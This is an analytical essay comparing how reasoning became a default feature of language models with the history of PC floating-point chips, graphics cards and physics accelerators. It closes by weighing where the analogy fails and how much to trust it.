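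Commercial pressure could lead developers to replace written reasoning with internal reasoning that isn't text. Companies already hide the written trace from customers. OpenAI's API charges for reasoning tokens but doesn't return them, and recent models can reuse their earlier reasoning later in a conversation without showing it to the customer. Customers would notice little if the trace stopped being text, and competitors would find it much harder to copy. For now, internal reasoning has produced mixed results, all in small models, while a written trace works with the training methods and software developers already have.

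## What the history of graphics processors and other components suggests

Reasoning went from a separate product to a setting inside ordinary models in less than two years. Some computer parts have followed a similar path. They started as expensive, optional add-ons that some people found useful. Programmers then began to assume that customers had them, and eventually every machine included them. If reasoning follows the same path, every language model will eventually include it.

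Few people seem to have made this argument about reasoning models in print. The closest version is in *The GPU's Second Act*, by the technology analyst Bajarin (2025). A graphics program can make an image more realistic by taking more samples of the light at each pixel, and Bajarin sees a reasoning trace as the same kind of hidden extra work that improves the result. He expects demand for computation to keep growing, because people have always found uses for more graphics power, and he expects AI to split into fast and slow tiers. His comparison is about how much computation people will want, so it doesn't test the argument about add-ons.

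### Floating point: from a second chip to every chip

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with a string of digits and an exponent. The first PC processors had no instructions for such numbers, so programs built each calculation from many simpler steps. In 1980, Intel introduced the 8087, a chip that PC owners could plug in beside the main processor. Intel had reserved a group of instructions for it, all starting with the same five bits. According to *Conditions in the Intel 8087 floating-point chip's microcode* (2025), the 8087 made floating-point operations up to 100 times faster.

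How much this helped depended on the program. If floating-point work takes up a share f of the running time, making that work 100 times faster speeds up the whole program by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/100).

A drawing program with f = 0.95 would run about 17 times faster, but a word processor with f = 0.01 would gain only 1%. The 8087 helped greatly with AutoCAD, spreadsheets and flight simulators, but most other office software hardly needed it.

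Floating point became standard anyway. Intel built it into the 486 processor in 1989 (Peddie, 2020, *Famous Graphics Chips*). Two years later, Intel began selling the cheaper 486SX, essentially the same chip with the floating-point unit disabled. The SX cost $258, the full chip $588, and an upgrade that restored floating point to an SX machine $799 (Tredennick, 1991). A customer who bought the SX and later the upgrade paid $1,057, nearly twice the price of the full chip.

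By January 1993, the SX was a separate, slightly smaller chip. The cheapest 486 with floating point still cost $317, compared with $123 for a somewhat slower SX, according to *Multivendor 386/486 Market Burgeoning* (Slater, 1993). Since the two chips were nearly the same size, most of the price difference must have been profit. Intel's next processor, the Pentium, came out that year with floating point in every version.

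Most PC owners still had little need for floating point, but it became universal because denser chips made it cheap to include. Slater also describes Intel integrating other components too early. The 486SL put the memory controller and other support functions on the processor, which doubled the chip's size, although separate chips could do the same work at very low cost. Slater judged it "over-integrated for today's economics" and expected such designs to make sense only once chips became denser.

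### Graphics: built in, but still sold separately

In November 1996, 3Dfx released Voodoo, a set of chips for a $300 card that drew only three-dimensional graphics, so the PC still needed an ordinary graphics chip for everything else. Peddie's *Famous Graphics Chips 3Dfx’s Voodoo* describes it as almost an instant success. Two years later, according to Peddie's *Famous Graphics Chips* (2023), 47 companies were designing or selling PC graphics chips.

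3Dfx gained little from the growth that followed. It kept its own programming interface, Glide, while the rest of the industry moved to Microsoft's DirectX, and game developers didn't want to pay to support both. At the end of 2000, 3Dfx sold its assets to Nvidia.

Simple built-in graphics had reached the PC before Voodoo. In June 1995, the Taiwanese company SiS put a graphics controller into a chipset, the support chips around the processor. Intel did the same in 1999 and put graphics into the processor's package in January 2010. By 2011, Intel and its rival AMD were selling processors with graphics on the same chip.

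Built-in graphics kept taking over functions that had been new on separate cards a few years earlier, while the cards stayed ahead by adding others. In 1999, Nvidia's GeForce 256 card took over transform and lighting, the calculations that turn a three-dimensional scene into a flat, correctly lit picture (Peddie, 2021, *Famous Graphics Chips*). PCs had previously done this work in software on the main processor. SiS offered transform and lighting in a chipset in June 2001.

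Integrated graphics made up 56.1% of PC graphics shipments in 2004 (Tom's Hardware, *Intel's market share in PC graphics approaches 40 percent*) and about 75% in the third quarter of 2026. For that quarter, Peddie counts 72.8 million PC graphics processors, or GPUs (*PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*, 2026), and 54.9 million integrated ones (*Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined*, 2026). That leaves 17.9 million separate GPUs for about 61 million PC processors, or 29 for every 100.

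In mid-2014, 32% of PCs had a separate GPU, according to TechPowerUp. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because some people buy cards for PCs they already own, but the share seems to have fallen only a little in twelve years. It may fall further soon. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, forecasts that sales of graphics cards will fall from 44.8 million in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028.

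In 1998, Jon Peddie, whose firm has tracked the graphics market for decades, predicted that integrated graphics would replace separate GPUs. He admitted the mistake around 2005 in *Integrated graphics will kill discrete*, a blog post published under his colleague Robert Dow's name. One obstacle was that integrated graphics shared the PC's main memory, which was too slow for demanding work. He also argued that some buyers would always want high-end graphics.

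### Physics cards and the wheel of reincarnation

In 2006, Ageia began selling a card that calculated how objects in a game fall, collide and break. Players had little reason to buy the card until many games used it, and studios had little reason to support it until many players owned one. The 2007 game *CellFactor: Revolution* was largely a showcase for the card. Nvidia bought Ageia in February 2008 and made its physics software, PhysX, run on ordinary graphics processors. The card disappeared, but Nvidia was still updating the software in October 2026.

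The card failed, but a more general part took over its function. Myer and Sutherland (1968) had described this kind of movement long before in *On the Design of Display Processors*, drawing on their own work on computer screens. Early computers sent each point of a picture to the screen themselves. To free the main processor, designers added a device that fetched the drawing commands from memory. It then seemed useful to let the device repeat a list of commands, and later to give it subroutines, until it had become a small computer that would itself benefit from a helper.

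Each trip around this circle added one more general-purpose computer to the original design. *Wheel of reincarnation*, an entry in a glossary of programmers' slang, also describes the work moving back to the main processor when somebody notices that supporting two different processors is inefficient. Then the cycle starts again. According to the entry, this has happened several times in graphics and at least once or twice in communications and floating-point processors.

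Floating point has arguably moved out again since then, because the heaviest floating-point work now runs on separate graphics processors. The cycle isn't guaranteed to continue, though. In the 2023 TUHS mailing-list discussion *Origins of the frame buffer device*, the programmer Rob Pike wrote that the wheel's bearings seemed to have "rusted solid" for about a decade.

Reasoning has already moved back and forth in a similar way. Alibaba split its hybrid model in two, while DeepSeek merged two models into one. Reasoning is now a setting inside a general model, but this arrangement may not be final either.

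### How a part for games became the basis of machine learning

Graphics processors also became important because programmers could use them for work other than graphics. Drawing a picture means doing the same calculation for millions of pixels, so a graphics chip has many small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Early chips could do only the graphics operations their designers had chosen. Later ones could run programs, and in 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics chips for other kinds of parallel calculation.

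Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplication, which repeats the same multiplications and additions many times, so they suited these chips well. In 2012, researchers in Toronto used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network that beat its competitors by a wide margin. Nvidia later added special units for matrix multiplication, called Tensor Cores, which Bajarin attributes to demand from AI.

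Shipments of GPUs for data centers reached 3.75 million in the third quarter of 2026, 29% more than in the previous quarter, according to Peddie. He says sales of graphics cards fell partly because AI's demand for memory had raised their price beyond what many gamers would pay.

Programmability also explains what happened to the physics card. Once graphics processors could run any parallel program, they could calculate physics too, and players already owned them.

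A reasoning trace is general in a similar way, because a model can write any kind of intermediate work in it. Developers trained the first reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming, and people now use such models as agents on many kinds of long tasks. But a programmable chip runs any program correctly, whereas a model's skill in mathematics transfers only partly to other work.

The history of graphics chips is a reason to expect unplanned uses for reasoning, but it can't show which ones. Someone who correctly predicted in 1996 that every PC would have three-dimensional graphics could still have failed to foresee that graphics chips would be used for machine learning.

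### How reasoning differs from a chip

A floating-point unit costs the same to make whether its owner uses it once or a billion times. Suppose it adds $10 to the cost of a chip, and one customer in ten values it at $150 while the others place no value on it. The average value is $15, so the unit is worth including in every chip, especially if designing a second chip without it would be expensive.

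Reasoning costs money even when it doesn't help. Suppose a trace costs 1 cent and is worth 15 cents on one question in ten, but nothing on the other nine. Reasoning on all ten questions costs 10 cents, for a net gain of 5 cents. Reasoning only on the question that needs it costs 1 cent, for a net gain of 14. A company that can tell the questions apart should therefore use reasoning selectively. If the price fell to a tenth of a cent, the net gains would be 14 and 14.9 cents, so the choice would hardly matter financially, though users would still have to wait for the unnecessary traces.

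Fast modes may last longer than the 486SX did, because skipping the reasoning trace saves money and time. Disabling the 486SX's floating-point unit didn't make the chip any cheaper to produce.

**Speed of spread.** Floating point took nine years to move from the 8087 to the 486, and three-dimensional graphics took 13 years to move from Voodoo into the processor's package. Reasoning took five months to move from o1-preview to the first hybrid model. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* describes 2025 as the year when step-by-step reasoning went from something users had to prompt for to something most new models did by default.

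Hardware features also spread slowly after they become standard. If people replace a fifth of all PCs each year, a feature in every new PC reaches only 40% of the machines in use after two years. A model developer can change the default for all its customers in a day and reverse it just as quickly. OpenAI took free users off its automatic router four months after introducing it. A high rate of use is therefore weaker evidence of permanence for reasoning than for a chip.

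**Dependence of other software.** Unlike the physics card, reasoning models could fit into existing applications with few changes, because they take in text and return text as other language models do. For the same reason, applications can easily go back to a model that doesn't reason.

Agents are harder to switch back to less reasoning. In tests by Kryukov and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna solved programming tasks only at its highest effort. A product that relied on it to solve those tasks would stop working if the model reasoned less.

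Separate graphics cards survived as a high-end tier, but separate floating-point chips for PCs did not. The difference seems to be that games continued to benefit from more graphics power. Bajarin thinks that what counts as good enough keeps rising, and he expects the same of AI.

Reasoning looks more like graphics than floating point in this respect, because most models still solve more hard tasks at higher effort. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception in the same test. A top tier will last only if customers keep seeing better results for the extra money.

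### What the analogy implies, and how far to trust it

If reasoning follows the hardware cases, basic reasoning will come with every general-purpose model at little extra cost, and abilities that are expensive today will move into cheap models within a few years. A costly top tier will also survive, as it did in graphics. Because of the difference in cost, the analogy is a much weaker guide to what share of questions models will answer with a reasoning trace.

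Several observations would count against it:

- A developer releases a successful frontier model that cannot reason at length.
- Companies or customers use reasoning on a smaller share of questions even as it becomes cheaper and faster.
- Cheap models stop catching up with the reasoning of older expensive ones.
- Higher effort stops improving results on the hardest tasks, so nobody pays for it.

A frontier model that did the same work internally would be harder to classify. The function would have moved deeper into the model, as floating-point arithmetic moved onto the processor, but the written trace would be gone.

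Nearly all new frontier models already offered basic reasoning by late 2026, so its availability can't test the analogy. The analogy is better tested by whether an expensive tier survives and whether reasoning is used on ordinary questions, because neither outcome is known yet.

Three cases are also very few. Count floating point and graphics as add-ons that became standard and the physics card as one that failed. If these were a random sample, and every success rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, the estimated chance that an add-on becomes standard would be

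(2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 60%,

with a 90% range from about 25% to 90%. Counting physics as a success, because graphics processors took over the function, raises the estimate to 80%.

The sample isn't random, either, because people remember the add-ons that caught on. Suppose there were 50 add-ons and 10 became standard. If histories include 8 of those 10 but only 4 of the 40 failures, a reader will see a success rate of 67% (8 of 12) when the true rate is 20%.

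Even specialists with good data have trouble forecasting the graphics market. Jon Peddie Research's *Q4’25 PC GPU shipments decreased by 1.3% from last quarter* forecast that 25% of PCs would have separate GPUs over the next five years. One quarter later, its *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by 7.5% from last quarter* lowered the figure to 12%. An analogy from graphics to language models can hardly be more reliable than these forecasts, and it should count for much less than direct evidence about what reasoning costs, how often people use it and how much it improves their results.
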